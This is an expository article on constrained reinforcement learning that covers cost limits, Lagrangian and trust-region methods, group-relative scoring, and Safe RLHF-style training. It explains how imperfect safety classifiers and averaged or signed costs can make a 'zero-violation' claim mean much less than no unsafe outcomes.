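# Cost Limits and Zero-Violation Constraints in Reinforcement Learning When Safety Is Judged by an Imperfect Classifier

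## Constrained reinforcement learning and its cost signals

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number that scores the result, and shifts towards the actions that scored well. Engineers use it to train simulated robots and to adjust the language models behind chat assistants. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which measures how unsafe the result was, and sets a limit on it. The program has to earn as high a score as it can while keeping its cost within the limit.

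A cost limit of zero is appealing because nobody wants a few collisions or a few dangerous answers. Applying the limit requires a way to measure the cost. A physics simulator can measure it exactly. There is no exact measure for written text, or for much of what happens outside simulators, so engineers use a classifier, a second program that labels cases safe or unsafe and is sometimes wrong. Training then reduces the number of cases the classifier labels unsafe, which is not the same as the number that are actually unsafe.

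### The constrained problem

At each step the program, or agent, is in some state, chooses an action, collects a reward and moves to a new state. Its policy, written π, assigns a probability to each possible action in every state. For a walking robot, the state is the position and speed of its joints, and the action is a set of motor torques. For a language model, one can treat the prompt as the state and the whole response as a single action.

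A good policy earns a high expected return,

J_r(π) = E[r_0 + γr_1 + γ²r_2 + …],

where r_t is the reward at step t, E averages over chance in both the policy and the environment, and the discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The expected cost J_c(π) is the same sum with costs in place of rewards. A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, is the problem

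maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d,

where d is the cost limit, or budget. Costs are often indicators. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, charged their simulated robots a cost of 1 for being in an unsafe state and nothing otherwise. If an episode can incur a cost of 1 at most once, and γ is 1, then J_c(π) is simply the probability that an episode turns out unsafe, and d = 0.05 allows one unsafe episode in twenty.

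Subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward is an alternative to setting a limit, but the right penalty is hard to choose. In one task that Achiam and colleagues built, a four-legged robot earns reward for running in a wide circle but must stay inside a region narrower than the circle. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot pursued reward and incurred very high costs. With a weight of 5, it avoided costs but never learned to earn any reward. An engineer could not have known from the task description to look between those two weights. A limit is easier to choose because it is in units that people can reason about, such as collisions per episode or harmful answers per thousand.

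### Adjusting the penalty during training

The Lagrangian method keeps the penalty and lets its weight move. The weight is the multiplier λ, and the problem becomes

maximise over π, minimise over λ ≥ 0: J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d).

This matches the original problem. If a policy's cost exceeds d, the bracket is positive, so increasing λ lowers the expression without bound and the policy cannot be the maximum. If its cost is below d, the bracket is negative, so the minimum is at λ = 0 and only the reward remains. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, use this form and point out that training with a fixed penalty is the special case in which λ never changes.

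In practice training goes round a loop:

1. Run the current policy and estimate its expected reward and cost from the episodes.
2. Change the policy slightly in the direction that raises J_r(π) − λJ_c(π). (The term λd does not depend on the policy.)
3. Update the multiplier: λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_c(π) − d)), where α is a small learning rate.

Suppose the cost limit d is 0.10, the step size α is 0.5, the multiplier λ is 1, and 30% of the latest episodes were unsafe. The multiplier rises to 1 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 1.10. If the share of unsafe episodes then drops to 4%, the multiplier falls to 1.10 − 0.5 × 0.06 = 1.07.

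The multiplier reacts to violations that have already happened, so it can lag. Only the final policy can be relied on to meet the limit, and only if training converges. When Achiam and colleagues trained the four-legged robot this way, its cost stayed roughly within the limit until about iteration 350, when the robot learned to run and its cost rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. On simpler tasks, they tried a very large initial multiplier of 1,000, which kept the cost within the limit but reduced the reward substantially.

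### Restricting each update

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), the method that Achiam and colleagues proposed, imposes the limit on each update before making it. The obstacle is that nobody knows what a new policy will cost until it has run. CPO gets round this by considering only policies close to the current one. A nearby policy visits nearly the same states, so data from the current policy π_k give a fair prediction of the new policy's cost. Each update chooses the π that

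maximises the predicted gain in reward,
subject to J_c(π_k) + (predicted change in cost) ≤ d
and D(π, π_k) ≤ δ.

Here D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and the policies within distance δ form the "trust region". CPO predicts the change in cost from cost advantages. An action's cost advantage is the extra cost it leads to, compared with what the current policy would incur on average from the same state. CPO averages these advantages over the states the current policy visits and the actions the new policy would take there, then divides by 1 − γ.

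Even this smaller problem is too hard to solve directly when the policy is a neural network. CPO therefore uses linear approximations of the reward and cost around the current policy and a quadratic approximation of the divergence. It solves this simplified problem, then shortens the resulting step until the sampled estimates satisfy the constraints. If the current policy is so far over the cost limit that no policy in the trust region gets back under it, CPO ignores reward for that update and moves in the direction that lowers cost.

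Because predictions err, the limit holds only approximately. Achiam and colleagues prove that, if each update solves the trust-region problem exactly, the cost afterwards is at most

d + √(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)²,

where ε is the largest average cost advantage, in absolute value, that the new policy has in any state. With the ordinary-looking values γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the second term comes to about 1,400 times ε, which is too loose to reassure anyone. The better evidence for CPO is experimental. It kept the cost near the limit in every task they tried, and almost exactly at the limit in the two simplest. In all but one of those tasks, though, the cost in question was a padded one: the true cost plus a learned estimate of the chance of soon entering an unsafe state. Both CPO and the Lagrangian method have further troubles when d is exactly zero.

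### Scoring responses against each other

Work on language models usually relies on lighter algorithms. For some years the most common was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which clips the training objective so that policy changes beyond a certain size bring no further gain. PPO also trains a second network, the value model, to predict how well a response will score, and rewards responses that beat the prediction. The value model is typically about as large as the language model.

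*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a replacement, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which does without the value model. For each prompt the language model writes a group of responses, each receives a score r_i, and the advantage of response i is

A_i = (r_i − group mean) / (group standard deviation).

If a model gives four answers to a mathematics question, two right (score 1) and two wrong (score 0), the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1 for the right answers and −1 for the wrong ones. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, with the same clipping as in PPO. If all four answers get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO often samples far more responses per prompt than PPO because it computes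 advantages by comparing responses within a group.

A cost limit can be added by scoring each response as r_i − λc_i, where c_i is its cost, and updating λ as before. Because the advantage is relative, a harmful response can still receive a positive advantage if the others in its group scored worse.

### Exact costs and judged costs

Much of what researchers know about these methods comes from Safety Gym, OpenAI's set of simulated tasks in which a robot must, for instance, reach a series of goals without entering hazardous areas or knocking over vases. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt and enlarged it with new robots, tasks and obstacles, and compared 16 algorithms across 54 environments. The simulator tracks the position of every object, so it never misses or falsely reports contact with a pillar, for example, and the cost is an exact record of the events that the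 designers chose to count.

Some language tasks come close to this. In mathematics, a simple rule can compare an answer with the known solution, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) uses a rule-based check of this kind for its rewards. No such rule can determine whether medical advice is dangerous. People can judge this, but doing so is slow and costs money, so training normally uses a classifier or a cost model, a network that learns from human or machine labels to predict the cost. The same is true of a robot's trajectory when the only record of it is a video.

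A judged cost can be wrong in two ways. Suppose a language model writes 1,000 responses, of which 100 are actually unsafe, and a classifier sorts them as follows.

| | Flagged as unsafe | Passed as safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In fact unsafe | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| In fact safe | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The false-positive rate is the share of safe responses that the classifier flags as unsafe, here 45 out of 900, or 5%. The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of unsafe responses that the classifier passes, here 20 out of 100, or 20%. The detection rate is the share of unsafe responses that it flags, here 80%. The true violation rate v is 10%, but training can use only the measured violation rate m, which is 12.5%.

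A false-positive rate of 5% means that the classifier flags 5% of safe responses. The share of flags that are mistaken is much higher, at 36% (45 of the 125 flags in the table), because safe responses far outnumber unsafe ones. Overall accuracy is not very informative either. This classifier sorts 93.5% of the responses correctly, but one that never flagged anything would score 90% on the same responses, with a miss rate of 100%.

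### Safe RLHF

The constrained setup reached language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In ordinary RLHF, people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the language model trains against the reward model's scores. But a single preference mixes helpfulness with harmlessness. A full answer to a request for help with a crime, for example, is more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) therefore asked annotators to rank helpfulness and harmlessness separately, then trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings. *BeaverTails* (2023) had described a Lagrangian version of PPO for a language model three months earlier, but *Safe RLHF* worked the method out in full, and later work such as *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025)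 starts from its formulation.

The cost model returns a number that can be positive or negative. Annotators also labelled each response as safe or unsafe, and training pushes the cost of unsafe responses above zero and that of safe ones below it. Dai and colleagues first write down the constraint that one would want: a cost of at most zero for every response to every prompt. They then set it aside as too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, and put a limit on the average instead:

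maximise the average reward, subject to (average cost) ≤ d.

In their notation the limit is −d, so a positive d makes it stricter. They enforce the limit with PPO and a multiplier, which they update on a logarithmic scale from a running average of the cost model's scores.

Once costs can be negative, a limit of zero on the average cost no longer rules out harmful responses. For example, four responses with costs of −3, −3, −3 and +5 average −1, which meets the limit, but the fourth is harmful. Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a model against a limit of zero on the same kind of cost, without reinforcement learning. The version they judged best had an average cost of −0.58, which meets the limit, but individual costs varied so widely (they report ±16.70) that, if the spread was roughly symmetric, nearly half of the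 responses lay on the harmful side of zero.

Dai and colleagues set the cost limit at 0 in the first of three rounds of training and at −3 in the other two. By human labels, the share of harmful responses on their evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% for the original model, Alpaca-7B, to 2.45% after the third round. They achieved this with an imperfect cost model. On test data it classified 95.62% of responses correctly in the first round, but only 84.54% and 85.88% in the second and third, after the researchers had begun to add prompts written to provoke harmful answers. These accuracy figures don't show how many of the errors were false alarms and how many were misses.

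The natural response to the remaining 2.45% is to tighten the limit again. How much would a tighter limit reduce reward, and can the true rate of unsafe behaviour reach zero when the classifier makes mistakes?

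## What a tighter cost limit costs in reward

A tighter limit rules out some policies, so the highest achievable reward either stays the same or falls. In some tasks an agent can eliminate its last few violations while losing almost no reward, but in others most of the reward depends on those violations. The loss is easier to study when costs are known exactly, because any shortfall then comes from the limit or the training method, not from classifier errors.

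### The best reward under each limit

Let V(d) be the highest expected return that any policy can earn under the limit d:

V(d) = max J_r(π) over all policies with J_c(π) ≤ d.

V never falls as d rises, because a policy that meets a strict limit also meets every looser one. Its graph also bends only one way. To see why, take the best policy under a limit d_1 and the best under another limit d_2. Before each episode, toss a biased coin, then follow the first policy with probability q and the second with probability 1 − q. This mixture earns qV(d_1) + (1 − q)V(d_2) on average, and its expected cost is at most qd_1 + (1 − q)d_2. The best policy under that in-between limit must do at least as well as the mixture, so

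V(qd_1 + (1 − q)d_2) ≥ qV(d_1) + (1 − q)V(d_2).

A function with this property is concave, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never passes above the graph. So if an engineer lowers the limit in equal steps, each step reduces the reward by at least as much as the one before.

The slope of V is the multiplier λ from the Lagrangian method, once training has settled on the right value. Call that value λ*. At λ*, the highest value that any policy can reach on J_r(π) − λ*(J_c(π) − d) is exactly V(d), so every policy satisfies

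J_r(π) ≤ V(d) + λ*(J_c(π) − d).

A policy that meets some other limit d′ has a cost of at most d′, so V(d′) ≤ V(d) + λ*(d′ − d). The right-hand side is a line with slope λ* that touches the graph of V at d and never falls below it, so λ* is the slope of V at d. If the graph has a corner there, λ* can be any slope between those on either side. Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh (2026), in *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection*, prove this for a learner that chooses among ready-made controllers. Under their bound, a policy can earn more reward than the best permitted one only by exceeding the limit, and then by at most λ* times the excess.

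The same inequality limits how steep V can be. If some policy's cost is δ > 0 below the limit, the inequality gives λ* ≤ (V(d) − that policy's reward)/δ, which is at most 1/δ when rewards lie between 0 and 1. As the limit approaches the lowest cost that any policy can achieve, δ shrinks to zero and the bound stops being useful, so the slope there may become very large or stay small.

### An example with three answers

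Suppose a language model can respond to a medical question in three ways, and the cost is the probability that the response does harm.

| Response | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0 | 0 |
| Careful answer | 0.6 | 0.02 |
| Bold answer | 1 | 0.2 |

With a limit of 0.2, the model can give the bold answer every time. At 0.02, it does best by always giving the careful answer. At 0.01, it does best by refusing half the time and answering carefully the other half, for an average reward of 0.3. At zero, it can only refuse. The slope of V is 0.6/0.02 = 30 between limits of 0 and 0.02, and 0.4/0.18, or about 2.2, between 0.02 and 0.2. Above 0.2, the slope is 0 because the model already gives the highest-reward answer every time.

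Tightening the limit from 0.2 to 0.02 prevents 18 harmful answers per hundred and lowers reward by 0.4. Tightening it from 0.02 to 0 prevents only two more per hundred and lowers reward by another 0.6.

The model could also have a fourth response available, a harmless answer with a reward of 0.55 and a cost of 0. This answer might explain the general principle and tell the user what to ask a pharmacist.

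| Limit d | V(d) with the first three responses | V(d) with the harmless answer added |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.55 |
| 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.575 |
| 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 0.20 | 1 | 1 |

Lowering the limit the last step to zero now reduces reward by 0.05 instead of 0.6, and the slope next to zero drops from 30 to 2.5. The model no longer needs to refuse under any limit. So the reward lost at a zero limit depends mostly on how good the model's best zero-cost answer is. A developer who insists on a zero limit may gain more by teaching the model good harmless answers than by improving the constrained training algorithm.

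With many prompts, the limit applies to the average cost across them, so the best policy incurs cost where it gains the most reward. For each prompt, it picks the response with the highest reward minus λ* times cost, mixing responses that tie. Its cost can therefore be well over the limit on some prompts and under it on others. Pandit and colleagues note the same effect in control tasks, where the best policy may exceed the limit from some starting conditions. They also analyse a stricter version of the problem, in which the limit applies to each starting condition separately.

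### Setting a limit or setting a weight

With a fixed penalty weight w, the model picks the response with the highest reward minus w times cost. For the original three answers, it picks the bold answer when w is below about 2.2, the careful one when w is between 2.2 and 30, and refusal when w is above 30. No weight fixes the harm rate at 10% or 1%. At each of the two switching points, two responses tie and every mixture of them scores equally well, so the harm rate could be anywhere between theirs.

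An adaptive multiplier has trouble at these ties too, since a small change in λ can flip the policy from one response to the other. Pandit and colleagues propose an algorithm that instead finds, before each episode, the smallest weight that brings the estimated cost down to the limit. If the estimate jumps past the limit at that weight, the algorithm mixes the policies on either side of the jump so that the estimated cost equals the limit. In two simulated control tasks, its total violation was six to nine times lower than that of methods that build up their weight from past violations. Those methods' weights also swung about three times as widely.

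Choosing a weight requires knowing how much reward one unsafe outcome is worth, in the reward's units. If retraining the reward model doubles its scores, the weight has to double too. To set a limit, a designer needs to know how often unsafe outcomes are tolerable and whether any policy can keep them that rare.

A weight does have the advantage of reflecting how much reward the developer would give up to reduce harm. Under a limit of 0.2, the model will always give the bold answer, even if its developer would gladly give up 0.4 in reward to make harm ten times rarer. If the developer judges that avoiding one harmful answer is worth, say, 10 in reward, a weight of 10 makes the model give the careful answer, which scores 0.4 against −1 for the bold one.

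Developers rarely know the right weight for a violation, and guessing it can give poor results. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) compared fixed weights with limits on a driving benchmark. The researchers trained a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters to plan four seconds of driving at a time. The main reward covered progress along the route, comfort and similar goals. The model also had to avoid at-fault collisions, stay on the drivable area and keep to the correct direction of travel. The researchers either added these three requirements to the reward with fixed weights or limited breaches of each to 1%.

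Before reinforcement learning, the model stayed on the drivable area in 78.9% of the real test scenes. Training with equal weights lowered this to 66.1%. With weights tuned to the model's earlier behaviour, including 0.8 for the drivable area, it was 76.5%. With limits it rose to 92.8%, still short of the 99% target. The progress score fell as this rate rose, from 0.954 with equal weights to 0.890 with tuned weights and 0.796 with limits.

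Girgis and colleagues found a similar pattern on school mathematics problems, where the reward favoured short answers and one of the limits applied to wrong answers. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with limits answered 88.7% of problems correctly and used about 257 tokens (word pieces) per answer. The same model trained with a method that combines several rewards but sets no limits used 127 tokens per answer and got 76.8% right.

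### How group scoring cancels the multiplier

GRPO adds a complication of its own. The simplest way to include a cost is to standardise the combined score S_i = r_i − λc_i within each group of responses:

A_i = (S_i − S̄)/σ_S,

where S̄ is the group mean and σ_S the group standard deviation. Suppose all the responses to a prompt earn the same reward and differ only in cost. Then S_i − S̄ = −λ(c_i − c̄) and σ_S = λσ_c, so

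A_i = −(c_i − c̄)/σ_c.

The multiplier λ cancels out. If one of four equally good responses is unsafe, with a cost of 1, its advantage is −1.73 and the others get +0.58, whether λ is 0.001 or 1,000. These advantages change only if λ is exactly zero.

When reward and cost both vary, the multiplier has some effect, though an irregular one. Girgis and colleagues show that the advantage is then

A_i = (σ_r/σ_S) × (standardised reward) − (λσ_c/σ_S) × (standardised cost).

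Here σ_S depends on λ and on how reward and cost vary together in that group. The same λ can therefore penalize cost strongly in one group and weakly in another.

This undermines the Lagrangian method because λ falls once the cost is below the limit, but the penalty stays at full strength in groups with equal rewards. The policy can then become more cautious than the limit requires and get less reward than V(d).

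Girgis and colleagues saw this in a simulated 10-by-10 grid, where an agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal. A fifth of the tiles were lava, and visiting one incurred a cost. Letting the agent's battery drop below 10% incurred a second cost. The researchers first tried nine fixed lava weights between 0 and 1. When they combined reward and cost before standardising, even the smallest non-zero weight, 0.01, brought visits to lava close to their minimum, so larger weights made little further difference. The cancellation would explain this, because when every episode in a group reaches the goal, the episodes earn equal rewards and differ only in their costs.

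They then replaced the fixed weights with limits of 0.01 on both lava and low battery. Both costs fell almost to zero early in training and stayed there, although the multipliers were small. Results also varied more between runs than with their alternative, which standardises reward and cost separately and combines them afterwards:

A_i = λ_r × (standardised reward) − λ × (standardised cost),

where λ_r is a weight on reward, and the weights always add up to 1. Here λ does not cancel. In the weight sweep, lava visits fell gradually as the weight rose, and the agent reached its goal more often. With limits, the agent let both costs rise towards 0.01, which left it freer to pursue the goal.

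Separate standardisation introduces its own distortion, and Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that it does not preserve the original Lagrangian objective. Dividing by σ_c gives each unit of cost more weight when violations are rare. In a group of eight responses, σ_c is 0.5 if four are unsafe and 0.33 if only one is, so a single violation carries about 1.5 times the weight that each of the four would. This may be desirable for safety, but it means λ is no longer the slope of V.

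In the driving experiment, combining first produced the opposite fault. The multiplier for the drivable area rose almost to its maximum, yet compliance stayed below its target while progress kept improving. Final compliance was 88.7%, compared with 92.8% for separate standardisation.

Even when a larger penalty weight does affect the training updates, it may not improve safety. In *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control*, Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026) trained a controller for a hybrid vehicle with a variant of GRPO. The battery had to finish each trip of 3,605 steps within 0.2 percentage points of a 55% charge. Late in training, 39.8% of trips met this requirement with a penalty multiplier of 100. The share rose to 79.7% with a multiplier of 350, then fell to 49.2% with 1,000. Rownak and colleagues attribute the drop to noisier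 training updates. This is plausible, but they ran the sweep with a single random seed.

### Sweeps in which the best policy is known

The two control tasks of Pandit and colleagues are small enough to solve exactly, so V(d) can be computed. Most experiments cannot measure it, because nobody knows whether training found the best policy. In the first task, a learner sees a simulated drone's starting position and payload and picks one of six controllers to bring it to a height of 1 metre. The loss is the tracking error, and the cost is the overshoot, or how far the drone rises above 1 metre. In the second, the learner picks one of eight thermostat schedules for a building each day. The loss is energy use, and the cost is discomfort in kelvin-hours (one kelvin-hour is one degree outside the comfort range for one hour). In both tasks, a higher loss means a lower V(d).

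| Task | Limit | Lowest possible loss | λ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | 2 cm | 0.116 | 0.11 |
| Drone | 1.75 cm | 0.1245 | 1.16 |
| Drone | 0.5 cm | 0.292 | 6.04 |
| Building | 30 kelvin-hours | 0.055 | 0.10 |
| Building | 10 kelvin-hours | 0.099 | 0.31 |
| Building | 2 kelvin-hours | 0.127 | 0.34 |

The multipliers refer to costs rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so they are comparable within a task but not between the two.

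The drone's average overshoot cannot go below about 0.44 cm, so a limit of zero is impossible to meet. With no limit, the overshoot is about 2 cm. Tightening the limit from 2 to 1.75 cm raises the loss by about 0.03 per centimetre, while tightening it from 1.75 to 0.5 cm raises the loss by about 0.13 per centimetre, roughly four times as much. The multiplier grows more than fiftyfold over the whole range, as expected when the limit approaches the lowest attainable overshoot.

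The building behaves more like the example with a harmless answer. Its lowest attainable discomfort is only 0.01 kelvin-hours a day, and the multiplier barely changes between limits of 10 and 2 kelvin-hours. Someone choosing a limit would learn more from these slopes than from any single result. They suggest that the building's operator could tighten the limit to at least 2 kelvin-hours without a sudden loss of reward, whereas the drone's reward is already falling steeply at 0.5 cm.

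Learning is also harder under tight limits. Pandit and colleagues measured regret, the total loss their learner accumulated beyond that of the best policy for the same limit. After 20,000 drone episodes, regret was 2 with a limit of 2 cm and 104 with a limit of 0.5 cm. Regret doesn't include the reward lost to the limit itself, which is much larger. Tightening the limit from 2 cm to 0.5 cm raises the lowest possible loss by 0.176 per episode, while a regret of 104 averages about 0.005 per episode.

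The slope also shows how large the penalty weight has to be. In the building task, the discomfort limit was 10 kelvin-hours and λ* was 0.31. When the researchers capped the weight at 0.1, discomfort stayed near 29 kelvin-hours for the whole run. With caps of 5, 10 and 100, it settled close to 10.

### Sweeps of trained policies

In larger tasks, a trained policy that meets the limit d and earns a reward R shows only that V(d) is at least R. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for constrained reinforcement learning, similarly notes that an agent already within its limit can still earn more with a better strategy. A curve of reward against limit therefore reflects both the effect of the limit and the shortcomings of the training method.

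*OmniPiano* (2026) trained four simulated robot hands to play a piece of music under a limit on actuator power. With CPO, which checks the predicted cost of each update, the two strictest limits (4.32 and 14.4) led to lower reward and less accurate playing than the two loosest (43.2 and 144), which is consistent with the theory. With CUP, which adjusts each update to bring it back within the limit, playing was least accurate under the loosest limit. Relaxing a limit cannot lower the best attainable performance, so this result must come from training or from chance, since each setting had only three runs. Both methods finished above the strictest limit.

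Safety can vary just as erratically with the cost limit. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026) compared methods for choosing medical treatment at cost limits from 2.8 to 3.3. One version of CPO kept patients' lactate at a safe level almost every time under some of these limits but did noticeably worse under others.

The same cost limit can also be lenient in one task and severe in another. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) imposed a limit of 20 on six Safety-Gymnasium tasks. The Lagrangian version of PPO, trained on the simulator's exact costs, ended with costs close to 20 in all six. It earned a return of 23.5 for navigating to goals, but its returns fell sharply for pushing a box and pressing buttons, to 1.81 and 2.62. Researchers usually avoid this by choosing a limit for each task that makes it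 neither too easy nor too hard. Such limits are convenient for comparing algorithms, but they aren't based on how many collisions anyone would accept. The customary limit of 25 seems to be one of them. In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) attribute it to Safety-Gymnasium and argue that using such thresholds confuses the problem statement with a setting of the algorithm.

To test how much the cost limit matters, Wagner and colleagues trained several existing methods with limits of 0 and 15. They report the share of episodes with no violation and a "safe reward", which is the average return with every unsafe episode counted as zero. The table gives their results for CPO and for TRPO-Lagrangian, which combines a multiplier with trust-region updates.

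| Task | Method | Safe reward, limit 0 | Safe reward, limit 15 | Safe episodes, limit 0 | Safe episodes, limit 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | CPO | 0.96 | 8.3 | 99% | 54% |
| Car Circle | TRPO-Lagrangian | 11 | 6.8 | 81% | 44% |
| Point Push | CPO | −1.2 | 0.24 | 77% | 61% |
| Point Push | TRPO-Lagrangian | −0.49 | 0.29 | 78% | 64% |
| Point Goal | CPO | −1.3 | 0.29 | 86% | 69% |
| Point Goal | TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.09 | −0.18 | 79% | 82% |
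| Swimmer Velocity | CPO | −3.8 | 0.00 | 99% | 0.1% |
| Swimmer Velocity | TRPO-Lagrangian | 1.3 | 0.00 | 33% | 0% |

Wagner and colleagues conclude that on the easier tasks, including Car Circle, the looser limit made the methods less safe without substantially improving reward. This is true of TRPO-Lagrangian but not of CPO, whose safe reward on Car Circle rose almost ninefold. CPO's average return must have risen even more, because safe reward excludes what CPO earned in the 46% of episodes that were unsafe.

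Most of CPO's jump from 0.96 to 8.3, though, was due to a failure of training and not to the zero limit itself. On the same task, the method that Wagner and colleagues propose achieved a safe reward of 7.5 with 99% of episodes safe, so high reward was possible with almost no violations, but CPO had failed to achieve it.

The comparison has a different problem in the swimming task. The robot incurs a cost whenever it exceeds a speed limit, and a cost limit of 15 allows it to do so repeatedly in every episode. Nearly every episode then counts as unsafe, so the safe reward is close to zero however well the robot swims. A policy can therefore satisfy a limit on the average cost per episode without completing any episode safely.

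## Different meanings of "zero violation"

"Zero violation" can mean merely that a policy stays within its cost limit. The swimming robot could do that while speeding in almost every episode. The phrase can also mean that nothing unsafe ever happens, which is how most people would understand it. Other uses fall between these two, and a result that holds in one sense often fails in another.

### Four claims about one policy

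Suppose a policy causes an unsafe event in 1 of every 100 episodes. If an unsafe episode has a cost of 1 and a safe one has a cost of 0, the expected cost per episode is 0.01. Whether this policy has "zero violation" depends on what the term is taken to mean.

| Claim | Condition | Does the policy satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| The final policy meets a positive limit | J_c(π) ≤ d, with d above 0 | Yes, if d is at least 0.01 |
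| Every policy used in training meets the limit | J_c(π_k) ≤ d at every update k | It depends on the earlier policies |
| No unsafe event occurs | J_c(π) = 0, with costs that are never negative | No |
| Signed costs average at most zero | E[C] ≤ 0, where the cost C can be negative | It depends on how safe episodes score |

With a limit of d = 0.05, a final policy that causes about 0.01 unsafe events per episode has a constraint violation, max(0, J_c(π) − d), of zero. Over a million episodes, it would still cause about 10,000 unsafe events.

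Meeting the limit throughout training is a stronger result than meeting it only with the final policy, because the earlier policies in a run could have been unsafe 30% of the time. The difference matters for a robot that learns among people. Wagner and colleagues set the issue aside by assuming that training takes place in a simulator or a controlled environment. Even a run that meets the limit throughout training can include accidents. If every policy in a run were unsafe in 1 episode of 100, the run would always meet a limit of 0.05, but 10,000 training episodes would include about 100 unsafe ones.

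Signed costs can make the same policy look even better. If each of the 99 safe episodes scores −1 and the unsafe one scores +10, the average is (−99 + 10)/100 = −0.89, well below the limit of zero. The average would exceed the limit only if the unsafe episode scored more than 99.

### From a zero limit to no unsafe events

Wagner and colleagues want policies that never enter an unsafe state. They write this as a condition on probability, P(c(s_t) > 0 at some step t) = 0, and then replace it with J_c(π) = 0, which ordinary constrained algorithms can work with. The replacement rests on a short argument:

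1. The cost is never negative at any step.
2. Every unsafe event has a positive cost.
3. The discount weight γ^t is positive at every step, so an episode's total cost C is zero only if the cost at every step is zero.
4. The expected total, E[C], is exactly zero.
5. A quantity that is never negative and has an expected value of zero must equal zero with probability 1.

It follows that the policy causes an unsafe event with probability 0, or "almost surely" never. The fifth step holds because if C were at least a with probability p, for any positive a, however small, then E[C] would be at least a × p, which is above zero unless p is zero.

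The second premise concerns the cost signal. If the designers forgot to count some kind of collision, or a classifier labels it safe, it adds no cost, and a policy can cause it in every episode and still have an expected cost of zero.

The fourth premise has to hold exactly, because discounting stops mattering only when the expected cost is exactly zero. If the expected cost is merely close to zero, accidents can still be frequent. With γ = 0.99, an unsafe event at step 500 adds only 0.99^500, or about 0.0066, to the discounted cost. A policy that has an accident at step 500 of every episode therefore has a lower expected cost than one that has an accident at the start of 1 episode in 100.

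A measured average cost of zero does not mean the expected cost is zero. A policy that is unsafe in 1% of episodes has about a 37% chance of completing 100 test episodes without an unsafe event.

### When very safe responses offset unsafe ones

Signed costs violate the first premise because a negative cost on one prompt can offset a positive cost on another. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, a model answers two prompts at costs of −10 and +5. The average is −2.5, which satisfies a limit of zero even though the second answer exceeds it.

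*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) relaxes a limit on every response's cost to a limit on the average cost, as Safe RLHF does. The change is easy to miss because the limit is zero in both cases.

The average also depends on the mix of prompts. Suppose a model's responses have an average cost of +5 on dangerous prompts and −10 on harmless ones. If a quarter of the prompts are harmless, the overall average is +1.25 and the model fails. If half are harmless, the average is −2.5 and the model passes with no change to its responses.

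Peng and colleagues tested whether this affects training. They chose prompts on which Alpaca-7B already had an average cost below zero, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Training with a limit on the average cost did not improve safety further, as expected, because training can focus on helpfulness once the limit is met. In repeated runs, about a third of each batch of 128 responses was still unsafe late in training.

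Their remedy is to clip each cost at zero before averaging. They replace C with C⁺ = max(C, 0) and require

E[C⁺] = 0.

In the two-prompt example, the clipped costs are 0 and 5, so the average is 2.5 and the model fails the constraint. Because clipped costs are never negative, they can average zero only if every response has an original cost of at most zero, with probability 1.

Their algorithm, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), divides each batch into safe and unsafe responses. It sorts them by the raw cost rather than the advantage, which only measures whether a response is more or less harmful than average. RePO trains on the safe responses for helpfulness alone, and on the unsafe ones for helpfulness minus λ times the cost, with the result multiplied by 1/(1 + λ). The penalty λ grows in proportion to the average clipped cost and never falls, though the researchers cap it.

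Peng and colleagues compared RePO with Safe RLHF on two models. The table gives the share of responses rated safe by the cost model used in training and by GPT-4o, a larger language model.

| Starting model | Further training | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
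| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | None | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

After training with Safe RLHF, the Llama model had an average cost far below zero, but nearly a quarter of its responses were still unsafe according to the cost model's scores. With RePO, that share was under a tenth. By the reward model's scores, both language models became slightly more helpful after RePO and slightly less helpful after Safe RLHF.

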